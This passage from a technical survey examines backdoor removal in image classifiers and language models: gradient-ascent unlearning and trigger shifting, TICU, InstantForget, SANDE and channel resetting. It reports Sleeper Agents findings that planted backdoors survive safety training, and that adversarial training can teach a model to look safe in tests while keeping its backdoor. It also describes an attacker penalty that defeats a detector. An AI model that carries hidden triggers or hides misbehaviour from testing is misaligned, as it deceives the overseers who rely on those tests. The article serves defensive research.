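| Third | 0.03 | +0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The network now classifies the image correctly if the second class is the right one, but if the third is right, the network still misclassifies the image even though the attack has failed. Stopping at a different step wouldn't help, because the attacker's class ranks first through the seventh step and the second class ranks first from the eighth.

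In a real network, the logits cannot vary independently because all inputs share the same weights, and this sharing can make the problem worse. If $h$ is the vector of activations that enters the last layer, the gradient for that layer's weights towards class $k$ is $p_k h$. The forget set contains many pictures with the same trigger. When training adds up their gradients, the part of $h$ that comes from the trigger accumulates, while the parts that come from the pictures differ and tend to average out. Training therefore ties the trigger to whichever runner-up class has the highest average probability.

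Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, named this outcome trigger shifting and analysed it for text classifiers. They argue that with more than two classes, the probability that gradient ascent takes from the attacker's class could go to any of the others, but because gradient methods follow the steepest direction, the trigger becomes linked to one particular class. With two classes, the probability can only go to the other class, so raising the loss on "positive" is the same as training the model to answer "negative" whenever the trigger appears.

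Zhao and colleagues also point out that ascent has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds because the gradient shrinks with the error, but ascent speeds up. In the example above, the first step lowers the attacker's logit by 0.10 and the tenth by 0.78. The loss $-\log p_{y^*}$ can grow without limit, and the retain term can't balance this because it can't fall below zero.

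### Measuring and limiting the shift

The usual test for a backdoor misses trigger shifting when there are only two classes. It adds the trigger to inputs from outside the attacker's class and counts how many the model assigns to that class. Suppose the attacker's class is "positive" and the repaired model calls every triggered review negative. The test uses only negative reviews, so the attack success rate is 0% and the repair looks perfect. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the trigger to test texts from every class and keep the original labels. On an evenly split test set, this model's accuracy on triggered texts would be 50%.

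They compare that accuracy with the accuracy of a model retrained on clean data only, also measured on text containing the trigger. They need this baseline because some triggers make a text harder to classify even for a clean model. Their simplest trigger is the meaningless word "mn", another is a fixed sentence such as "I watch this 3D movie", and the hardest rewrites the whole text in a rare sentence structure.

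In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) used the same kind of test on a larger scale, with 45 combinations of five language models, three datasets and three attacks. The datasets are SST-2 (positive or negative excerpts from film reviews), HSOL (hateful or non-hateful social media posts) and AG News (news items on four topics). One baseline, Negative Preference Optimization, is a gentler variant of gradient ascent that treats the triggered outputs as answers to avoid. On SST-2 with rewritten sentences, it cut the attack success rate of a LLaMA-2 model to 5.96%, but triggered accuracy was only 66.89%, compared with 78.99% for the retrained reference model.

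SST-2 has about as many positive as negative reviews, so these two figures imply that the model misclassified roughly 60% of the triggered reviews that truly belonged to the attacker's class. The rewriting explains some of those errors, as the reference model's score shows, but hardly all of them. The result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, keeps both terms of the original objective but uses a dynamic penalty to weaken the second, the ascent term, as unlearning proceeds. A third term penalises moving the weights too far from a clean base model.

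To see why this could work, we can treat each logit as the sum of a part from the text and a part from the trigger. In the backdoored model, the trigger greatly increases the logit of the attacker's class. Ascent reduces that contribution, and when it reaches zero, the text alone determines the answer. Further ascent makes the trigger count against the attacker's class and in favour of another. A term that fades out is more likely to leave the trigger's contribution near zero, although nothing in the loss identifies that point.

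For each of the 45 combinations in their comparison, Chapagain and colleagues list the strongest of three baselines: plain gradient ascent, Robust Gradient Ascent and Negative Preference Optimization. Robust Gradient Ascent was strongest in 38, Negative Preference Optimization in seven, and plain gradient ascent in none. In 37 of those 38, Robust Gradient Ascent brought triggered accuracy to within about five points of the retrained reference model. In the other, a Mistral model on AG News with rewritten sentences, the gap was 32.58 points.

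Ascent also harms performance on clean inputs. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, attribute the frequent failure of unconstrained ascent methods to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. This dependence is strong in poisoned data. A film review with a trigger still contains ordinary review words, so raising the loss on it changes the weights for those words too. Li, Yuan and colleagues, in *UPGP*, address this by projecting the unlearning gradient to be orthogonal to the gradients of clean data.

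Another way of keeping ascent under control is to go in the opposite direction first. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They take the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ and train them further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's labels, which strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$. Then they subtract a multiple of the change:

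$$\hat\theta = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

In a single small training step, the weights change by minus the gradient times the step size, so subtracting that change amounts to one step of gradient ascent. The two methods differ over many steps. Ordinary training on the attacker's labels doesn't diverge, because it lowers a loss that cannot go below zero. The defender chooses the length $\alpha$ afterwards by trying several values on a validation set.

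For every combination of three datasets and three triggers, this method reduced average attack success to 1.96% or less, while clean accuracy fell by one to four points. Both measures can miss trigger shifting. Because the subtraction is so close to gradient ascent, triggered accuracy would also be worth testing.

### Triggered inputs with correct labels

When the defender knows the correct label $y$ of the underlying image or text, the simplest alternative is to minimise the ordinary cross-entropy on the triggered input, $\ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)$. Wang and colleagues used this repair in Neural Cleanse after reconstructing the trigger.

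A unit descent step now raises the logit of the correct class by $1-p_y$ and lowers every other logit by that class's probability. The attacker's class has the highest probability, so its logit falls most. If the third class in the earlier example is correct, the first step changes the four logits by −0.90, −0.06, +0.97 and −0.01. After two steps the correct class has the highest probability, 0.44, and the steps become smaller as that probability approaches 1. Ascent needed eight steps to displace the attacker's class, and then it promoted the wrong class.

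Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested this repair on two image networks and three datasets, assuming that the defender has the exact trigger. When the trigger was a sticker, a blended image or a slight warp of the picture, attack success fell to about the level of random guessing, and the networks kept most of their accuracy on clean images. The repair relies on many examples that share one pattern, so it unsurprisingly failed to remove a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image.

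Even where the repair worked, Abad and colleagues found other patterns, which they call alternative triggers, that made the network output the attacker's class. They conclude that the repair stops the original trigger from activating the backdoor but doesn't remove the backdoor. Their search changes the pixels of a clean image to increase both the probability of the attacker's class and the movement of the hidden activations along the "backdoor direction", the average difference between the activations of triggered and clean images. Other repairs did no better against this search. On CIFAR-10, Neural Attention Distillation reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 7% and 10%, but the alternative triggers succeeded between 63% and 85% of the time.

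I don't think these figures prove that the backdoor survived. The search computes a separate change for each image and can alter each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. Changes that large can usually make an image classifier with no backdoor predict any chosen class. The case for alternative triggers therefore depends on whether movement along the backdoor direction is specific to the backdoor.

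### Making the output independent of the trigger

Chapagain and colleagues go one step further than correct labels. Their method, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. For each clean text $x$ it draws a trigger $t$ from a distribution $P_T$, inserts it to make $x^t$, and minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

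$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x^t)) + D_{KL}(f_\theta(x^t)\,\|\,f_\theta(x))\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos(h_\theta(x),h_\theta(x^t))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \|\theta-\theta_b\|_2^2$$

The first term preserves the model's performance on clean text. The second compares the two output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero only when they are identical. The divergence is not symmetric, so the term includes it in both directions. The third term makes the hidden activations $h_\theta$ of the two texts point in the same direction, and the last keeps the weights near those of the backdoored model, $\theta_b$.

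A correct label only requires that the right class come out on top. The second term asks for more, since it penalises any change in the probabilities, including a shift towards a class the attacker never chose. Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a limit on that shift:

$$TV(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The total variation distance $TV$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any class or group of classes. If the divergence for a text is 0.02, the distance is at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.10$. Inserting the trigger can then lower the leading class's probability and raise another class's probability by at most 0.10 each, so the text keeps its label if the leading class is ahead by more than 0.20.

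This bound holds for texts and triggers on which the divergence is that small. Training only lowers the average divergence over the triggers in $P_T$, and Chapagain and colleagues state that the bound is no guarantee for other triggers or of data deletion.

The method therefore assumes that the defender knows which triggers to draw. In the experiments, the clustering method CUBE first picks out suspicious training texts, and words or phrases that are unusually common in them become the triggers. For the rewriting attack, a recovered sentence template is used instead. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how many of the suspicious texts were actually poisoned, or run the method with the true triggers for comparison. A poor result may therefore be due to the detection as much as to the loss.

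TICU beat the strongest baseline in 30 of the 45 combinations on the paper's main measure, the difference in triggered accuracy from the retrained reference model. The table shows six of these combinations, and TICU clearly won three of them.

| Model, dataset and trigger | Triggered accuracy, retrained reference | Triggered accuracy, TICU | Triggered accuracy, best baseline | Attack success, TICU | Attack success, best baseline |
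|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, SST-2, rewritten sentence | 78.99% | 79.35% | 66.89% | 19.96% | 5.96% |
| Qwen2, SST-2, fixed phrase | 94.01% | 93.74% | 91.39% | 6.36% | 3.25% |
| BERT, HSOL, rare word | 95.00% | 95.21% | 93.68% | 5.47% | 5.85% |
| LLaMA-2, SST-2, rare word | 96.12% | 93.25% | 95.02% | 9.87% | 7.24% |
| Qwen2, HSOL, rewritten sentence | 74.00% | 70.95% | 74.02% | 56.96% | 46.93% |
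| Mistral, AG News, rewritten sentence | 78.50% | 46.80% | 45.92% | 69.07% | 68.55% |

TICU's advantage was most consistent on BERT, a small model whose weights were all trainable, where it won eight of nine combinations. Across the datasets, it won twelve of fifteen combinations on SST-2, ten on AG News and eight on HSOL. Some of these wins mean little. The last row of the table counts as a win, although both methods left the model more than 30 points below the reference.

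TICU did less well on attack success. It had the lower rate in only 17 of the 45 combinations, and in just one of the 15 with rewritten sentences. (One of its higher rates, 60.30% against 7.48%, is probably a misprint, because the triggered accuracy beside it is 95.29%.) But a low rate is not always a good result. In the first row, the baseline's rate is 5.96% partly because it assigns too many triggered texts to the other class. High rates for rewritten sentences are also hard to interpret, because the rewriting causes clean models to make errors. On HSOL, BERT had an attack success rate of 47.55% after TICU, although its triggered accuracy was within 0.12 points of the reference.

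Chapagain and colleagues also removed the terms one at a time. Removing the prediction term raised attack success in every setting they tested, and removing the representation term did less harm. Removing the term that keeps the weights near those of the backdoored model had the biggest effect. For Qwen2 on AG News with a rare-word trigger, it raised attack success from 9.33% to 40.93%. This is surprising because the term pulls the model back towards the weights that contain the backdoor. They suggest that the term stabilises training, which is plausible but untested.

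### Resetting the features of suspicious inputs

All of these methods change the weights. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) addresses cases where a defender can't do that, for instance because the model is already deployed. It édits the activations of the last hidden layer while the model runs.

An obvious edit is to find the direction in which the trigger shifts these activations and remove it. Yu tested this under highly favourable conditions, including access to 5,000 training images both with and without the trigger, and it mostly failed. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 13.9% for a sticker but stayed at 68.3% for a warp, 88.8% for a blended image and 94.1% for a faint wave pattern. For all four triggers, the direction found was almost parallel to the last layer's weights for the attacker's class, with a cosine of at least 0.93, so the failures were not caused by missing the direction.

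Finding the right direction is not enough, because the edit must also overturn the decision. Let $m$ be the lead of the attacker's class over the next-best class in the logits. If the edit lowers the attacker's logit by $\delta_t$ and raises the best of the other logits by $\delta_o$, the prediction changes when

$$m < \delta_t + \delta_o$$

This condition usually held for the sticker, and the edit changed 85.8% of predictions. For the wave pattern, the lead was too large, and the edit changed 6.0% of predictions.

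This finding also bears on the alternative triggers of Abad and colleagues. Their backdoor direction is the average difference between triggered and clean activations, much like the one Yu examined. If it nearly coincides with the direction of the attacker's class, then any attack that pushes an image towards that class will move the image's activations along the backdoor direction, whether or not the attack uses the backdoor.

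InstantForget separates finding a suspicious input from correcting it. From clean images, the defender computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations $h$, and scores each new input by its Mahalanobis distance

$$s(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

This measures how far $h$ lies from the average, relative to how much clean images vary in that direction. The defender sets a threshold that about 10% of clean images exceed. When an input exceeds it, the method replaces $h$ with $(1-\beta)h+\beta M_n$, where $M_n$ is the mean activation of clean images from all classes except the attacker's. Other inputs pass through unchanged.

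On CIFAR-10 this cut the average attack success rate over the four triggers from 99.5% to 7.1%. Nearly all of the remainder came from the warp trigger, which still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2% overall, and from 96.9% to 84.7% on images of the attacker's class. The best of four weight-changing repairs that Yu ran on the same networks left an average attack success rate of 33.0%.

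In the main experiments $\beta$ is 1, so every flagged input receives exactly the same activations $M_n$, and the last layer must give them all the same class. For example, a truck and a frog that both carry the trigger sticker get the same class. This is trigger shifting by design. Yu does not measure accuracy on triggered inputs, but it can hardly be much better than chance, so the headline number needs careful interpretation. The method is useful for blocking the attacker's chosen class, but it does not recover the correct one.

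The method also needs more than the clean data on which it is said to be calibrated. The defender must know the attacker's class to compute $M_n$, and Yu chose the threshold and $\beta$ with the help of triggered validation images. These settings carried over to six of eight network designs. On the other two, VGG16-BN and EfficientNet-B0, attack success stayed at 89.1% and 72.0% because the distance score flagged only 10% and 27% of the triggered images. A trigger that slightly shifts the points of a 3D shape was similarly hard to detect and still succeeded 51.4% of the time.

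An attacker who anticipates the method can defeat it. Yu trained backdoored networks with an extra penalty that keeps the activations of triggered images close to the centre of the clean ones. The score still flagged 96.9% of triggered images, but attack success after the reset was 99.6%. With $\beta$ at 1, the reset moves every flagged input to $M_n$, the centre of the clean activations, so the last layer must assign $M_n$ itself to the attacker's class. The network learned this association from the penalty.

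## Removing language-model backdoors whose trigger is unknown

A defender who has the trigger can train a language model to ignore it, but often only the attacker knows it. Searching for the trigger is harder in text than in images, because gradient descent can adjust pixel values in small steps, but words are discrete. A simpler approach is to train the model on good behaviour in general and hope that this also removes the backdoor.

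### Sleeper Agents and standard safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this idea by planting backdoors in language models and then applying the usual safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also survived adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

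Standard training does little to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, because the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger. The loss on those prompts is low, so gradient updates barely change the weights that respond to the trigger. Adversarial training on prompts that only resemble the trigger can even make the backdoor more specific, because the model can lower its loss by limiting its misbehavior to the exact trigger.

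Later experiments on smaller models mostly gave similar results. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B to answer "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples left the attack success rate between 94.88% and 99.92%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left it at 99.80% or more.

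How well a backdoor survives depends on the model and the training settings. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on clean data cut a phrase trigger's success rate from 96.6% to 22.8% on Mistral-7B but left it at 100% on Llama-3-8B. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) re-examined a defence called CROW that used a learning rate five to ten times the usual one. At normal rates CROW worked much less well, and plain fine-tuning at CROW's high rate also cut attack success considerably. Some reported successes may therefore be due more to large training steps than to the defence itself.

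### Removing one backdoor and testing the others

A defender who knows one backdoor's trigger might be able to use it to remove other backdoors whose triggers are unknown. Bouger and colleagues tested this on two models from each of three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon. One model in each family had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the other had 8 billion. They used eight backdoors of four kinds. Two switch the output to French or German, two make its tone positive or negative, two produce "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two put the output in upper or lower case. Each backdoor has its own trigger of three rare words.

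They planted all eight backdoors in the Qwen and Llama models by continuing pretraining, the initial training on general text, for 50 steps of 1,024 sequences each. Each backdoor took up 1% of every batch.

They then removed each backdoor separately, starting from the fully backdoored model each time and training for 20 steps on fresh web pages. They inserted the trigger into 1% of these pages, leaving each page otherwise unchanged, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger. This makes only about 200 triggered examples, counting each sequence as one example. A control run used the same kind of pages without triggers.

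The researchers measured attack success by adding each trigger to 1,000 unseen texts and checking the next 25 tokens for the planted behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost intact. Most of these effects worked in both directions. The control run left the backdoors working, so the extra training on clean text can't explain the transfer.

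The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, as their attack success stayed close to 100% on average when other kinds were removed. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model, which the other removals don't change enough.

Transfer also rose with the learning rate. As the share of triggered pages grew, transfer rose steeply and then levelled off.

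### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

To explain why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compare what each removal changes inside the model. Let $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the activations that component $\ell$ produces at the last token of a text $x$. A component is either a feed-forward layer, which processes each token position separately, or an attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The shift at that component is the distance between its activations before and after a removal:

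$$d^{(\ell)}(x) = \delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\, h_T^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

The main analysis uses cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) for $\delta$. Averaging this distance over many texts gives one number per component, and these numbers form a shift profile $\bar d$.

The next step is to find out what a successful removal of backdoor $b$ looks like. Let $D_b$ be a set of English texts that end in the trigger of $b$. The reference profile $d_{\text{ref}}(b)$ is the shift on these texts at the end of the removal that targets $b$ itself. For a removal that targets another backdoor $b'$, the Cross Activation Shift Distance after $k$ steps is

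$$\mathrm{CASD}^{k}_{b',b}(D_b) = \big\| \bar d^{\,k}_{b'}(D_b) - d_{\text{ref}}(b) \big\|_1$$

The distance between the two profiles is the sum, over all components, of the absolute differences between them. Suppose a model had three components, and removing the French backdoor directly shifted them by 0.30, 0.02 and 0.10. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.25, 0.02 and 0.12 on texts with the French trigger, the distance is 0.05 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.07. Before the German removal starts, its shifts are all zero, so the distance is 0.42.

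The distance closely tracked the remaining attack success. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put all cases in the same order, was between 0.875 and 0.945 on the four Llama and Qwen models. It was often lower for individual backdoors, such as 0.537 for the French backdoor on Llama-3.2-1B. On Qwen3-8B, the correlation also depended on the choice of $\delta$, falling from 0.904 with cosine distance to 0.725 with Euclidean distance.

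Attack success appears to stay high as the distance shrinks, then drop sharply once the distance falls below a critical value. For the French backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B, the successful removals were those that ended at a distance below about 300. The scale differs between models and backdoors, so this number does not apply to other cases.

Gaperon's developers had deliberately planted French and German switches during pretraining, so Bouger and colleagues could test backdoors from an earlier stage of training. They added the other six backdoors afterwards. On Gaperon-8B, removing either language switch also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language switches, and removing the language switches weakened the lower-case backdoor. The correlation was lower for the Gaperon models, at 0.721 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.695 on the smaller one. The threshold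 was higher for the backdoors from pretraining.

The correlation doesn't prove that similar shifts cause the transfer. A removal that happens to suppress the French backdoor has to change the activations after the French trigger, and they will probably come to resemble those of a direct removal whatever the cause. The measure also records how far each component's activations moved but not in which direction, so two opposite changes of the same size would count as identical. And it requires the trigger of $b$, so a defender can't calculate it for a backdoor that is still unknown.

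### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Bouger and colleagues propose using this transfer as a defense. A developer would plant their own backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, hoping that this would also disable any that an attacker had planted. The owner of a finished model could do the same by adding new backdoors and then training them away.

The study's main limitation is that all its triggers consist of three rare words. The model may have learned to ignore strange groups of three words, which might not help against a real attacker who uses another form of trigger. This could explain much of the result but not all of it, because the fixed-sentence backdoors have the same form of trigger and survived when other kinds of backdoor were removed.

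In one check, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-tone one, but removing the positive-tone backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to the choice of this pair and say the case backdoors would have been a better match for the French one. The check is therefore largely inconclusive, although the effect on the French backdoor suggests that some transfer doesn't require the triggers to share a form.

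Planting backdoors may also reduce a model's general performance. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Qwen3-8B fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during insertion, and the removals lowered its score by at most another half a point. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.9 points during insertion, and Gaperon-8B improved. The study attributes the losses to the extra training on web pages. This is plausible, but the control run started from the backdoored model, so the study didn't measure how scores would have changed during the insertion phase without backdoors.

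Lin and colleagues had already tried planting new backdoors in compromised models and then removing them. Their method, Locphylax, first trains the suspect model to give a harmless fixed answer, "What can I say", after either of two new triggers. An extra loss term pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. The attacker's trigger then often produces the new answer too, even though the defender has never seen that trigger. The defender then trains the model to answer normally after the two planted triggers, which also corrects its response to the attacker's trigger.

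They tested this with attackers' triggers that were a word, a phrase or a paragraph long. On film reviews, average attack success fell from 95.60% to 5.88% on Mistral-7B, from 94.98% to 2.92% on Llama-3-8B and from 99.33% to 4.42% on Qwen2.5-7B. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Fine-tuning on clean reviews alone left average attack success at 41.47%, 90.29% and 89.58%, respectively.

The method removed triggers of very different lengths, which partly addresses the worry about a shared form, but the results leave more doubt about shared behaviour. In Lin and colleagues' most closely analysed case, the attacker's backdoor adds "Aha" to the start of the answer, so it produces a short fixed phrase, as the planted backdoors do. This similarity may have helped, since Bouger's fixed-sentence backdoors resisted other kinds of removal. However, Locphylax also worked on models whose backdoors came from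 corrupted human feedback or direct edits to the weights, leaving attack success at no more than 8.25%.

### Simulating the trigger

Users may notice a strange response long before anyone works out what set it off. SANDE (Simulate and Eliminate), the method that Li and colleagues propose, starts from such a response $r$. It is the counterpart of reconstructing a trigger for an image classifier, but it avoids the search over words by working directly on the embeddings that the model computes from them. The defender puts a short sequence of adjustable vectors $p$, called a parrot prompt, in front of clean prompts $x$. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts $p$ to make the bad response likely:

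$$\min_p \; -\sum_x \log \Pr(r \mid p, x)$$

The vectors need not correspond to any real words. The defender then freezes $p$ and trains the model to give the clean answer $y$ in its presence:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(y \mid p, x)$$

This second stage works like training on triggered inputs with correct labels, except that $p$ replaces the trigger. It reduced the attack success rate of the "You are stupid" backdoor to 0.34% or less in all four combinations of model and dataset. It worked equally well when the defender knew only the first token of the response.

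Using the parrot prompt instead of the real trigger reduces general ability somewhat. With the real trigger, MMLU scores changed by less than one point in either direction. With the parrot prompt, they fell by 0.20 to 2.78 points, and by 2.08 to 4.47 points when the defender knew only the first token. Li and colleagues suggest that the parrot prompt is less effective than the real trigger.

SANDE also assumes that the response begins with something recognisable. This is reasonable for an insult, and the method worked even when the backdoor chose at random among several insults. If the backdoor instead switches the output to French or inserts a flaw into a program, the first token is different each time, so it is less clear what the defender would aim for.

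The clean answers can come from the backdoored model itself instead of from people. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a frozen copy of that model as a teacher. Once the defender has identified the trigger, the teacher receives a prompt without it, and the model being trained receives the same prompt with it and is trained to match the teacher's predictions. This works because a backdoored model normally answers well when the trigger is absent.

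### Overwriting suspicious word embeddings

A defender who has the poisoned training data can look for the trigger's words there. To make these words stand out, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, train only the model's word embeddings. Relying on the trigger is the easiest way to lower the loss on poisoned texts, so the trigger's embeddings move further than those of ordinary words. With a rare-word trigger, this gap in movement was about ten times as large as when they trained the whole model.

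The method repeats this search three times with small variations and collects the tokens whose embeddings changed most. Replacing these embeddings completely would also erase the tokens' normal meanings, so the method replaces only the entries that changed by at least the average over the whole vocabulary. Each of these entries takes the value at the same position in the embedding of the padding token, a meaningless filler that brings texts to equal length. The method then fine-tunes the model a little on clean data.

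On film reviews classified by BERT, attack success fell from 100% to 5.97% when the triggers were rare words and to 5.50% when the trigger was a fixed sentence. For triggers that consist of a sentence structure, it fell from 90.46% to 24.36% on the reviews and only from 100% to 37.39% on news items. Jiang and colleagues explain that the method works on sentence structures at all because the rewritten sentences often contain conjunctions such as "when" and "if", so the backdoor still depends partly on particular words. When they poisoned only 0.7% of the data with the fixed sentence, the method reduced attack success from 92.37% to 7.36%, while most other defences they ran did almost nothing.

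The evidence comes from text classifiers, including a version of Llama-2-7B trained to classify reviews. A sentiment classifier can lose part of the meaning of a few words without much harm, but a chatbot needs its whole vocabulary. A trigger such as "Current year: 2024" is made of words a chatbot uses all the time. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the method suits more advanced language models.

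*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also begins by detecting poisoned inputs, but then trains a student model to differ from the backdoored model on those inputs. Trigger shifting is a risk, as it is with gradient ascent.

### Finding what different backdoors have in common

Li and Kim assume neither a known trigger nor a known response, and they don't need a clean copy of the model for comparison. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy trains on 500 clean examples and the other on the same examples plus versions with a new trigger and a new bad response. Subtracting the weights of the first from those of the second gives

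$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{bd}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Both copies contain the attacker's backdoor, if there is one, and both have seen the same clean text. These influences largely cancel, so $\Delta_i$ mostly shows what it takes to learn a new backdoor. Li and Kim then score each channel $j$, which is one of the internal units of a feed-forward layer:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}$$

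The first term is large if learning a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if the six backdoors change it in the same direction. The method resets the highest-scoring channels (3% of them on Llama-2-7B) to random weights, then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

The table shows attack success averaged over five kinds of trigger. For the two CodeLlama models, which write programs, it shows attack success for a single trigger.

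| Model | Planted behaviour | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Channel reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Insults | 28.16% | 29.96% | 10.94% | 2.10% |
| Llama-2-13B | Insults | 52.37% | 52.18% | 17.87% | 3.20% |
| Mistral-7B | Insults | 57.84% | 45.48% | 27.18% | 3.58% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 82.01% | 82.66% | 45.64% | 6.67% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusals | 87.75% | 87.82% | 61.77% | 26.46% |
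| CodeLlama-7B | Malicious line of code | 67.36% | 64.13% | 14.71% | 2.01% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Malicious line of code | 76.34% | 71.23% | 3.78% | 3.24% |

The paper prints 84.75% for the unrepaired Llama-2-13B with refusals, but the five results behind that figure average 87.75%. Some of the insult backdoors hardly worked even before repair, which lowers the averages in the first rows. On Llama-2-7B, two of the five succeeded less than 5% of the time.

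The idea of a shared direction contributes less than the formula suggests. In a test with refusals on Llama-2-7B, ranking channels by the first term alone reduced attack success to 10.26%, compared with 10.66% for the full score. Ranking by the second term alone left it at 77.04%. Adding the second term to the first preserved slightly more of the model's general ability.

Choosing how many channels to reset is also difficult in practice. The best share varies between models and tasks, from 3% on Llama-2-7B to 8% on Llama-2-13B, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose it by measuring attack success.

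The claim to need no prior knowledge holds for the trigger, but a defender still has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. Li and Kim found channels using insults after a single trigger word, then reset those channels in models with other backdoors. This worked well against insults with other triggers, cutting attack success from 60.00% to 5.00% in the hardest case. Against a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, attack success only fell from 98.84% to 84.26%, whereas resetting channels found using refusals cut it to 7.54%.

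Two related methods use models other than the suspect one. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a prototype of a backdoor from a collection of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses the parts of a suspect model that match it. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on a small amount of clean data and merges its weights with the suspect model's, which dilutes the backdoor without trying to locate it.

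## Training a speech generator to answer a protected voice with another one

When a speaker asks for protection, it is hard to decide what the speech generator should do instead of copying the voice, because no other voice is the correct one. Unlearning a backdoor doesn't raise this problem, since a stop sign with a sticker still has a correct label and a language model can give its normal reply to a prompt that contains a trigger. The best-known method for protecting speakers trains the generator to pick a voice at random when it is prompted with a protected one.

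### How a generator copies a voice

In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained a speech generator to fill gaps in recordings. During training, the network reconstructs a hidden stretch of a recording from the remaining audio and a transcript of the whole recording. The transcript supplies the words, so everything else about the sound, including the voice, mood and background noise, has to come from the surrounding audio. The English version learned from 60,000 hours of audiobooks without speaker labels.

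To copy a voice, the user supplies a few seconds of it with a transcript, adds the new text, and marks everything after the sample as missing. The network fills the gap with the new text spoken in the same voice. It can do this for speakers who weren't in its training data because it has learned to continue whatever voice it is given.

Let $x$ be a recording, stored as a spectrogram that gives the strength of 80 frequency bands 100 times a second. Let $y$ be its text, and let $m$ be a mask that is 1 on the hidden stretch and 0 elsewhere, so that the network hears $x_{\text{ctx}} = (1-m)\odot x$. Voicebox turns random noise into speech by a technique called flow matching. In training it mixes noise $x_0$ with the real recording in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1,

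$$w = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x$$

and the network $v_\theta$ has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the speech:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big( (x - x_0) - v_\theta(w, t, y, x_{\text{ctx}}) \big) \big\|^2$$

(The published formulas include a further constant that is almost zero.) The network generates speech by starting from pure noise and moving it in small steps along the predicted direction. It can also generate speech from a text without a voice sample, in which case the voice depends on the noise and changes from one run to the next.

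### Retraining without the protected speakers

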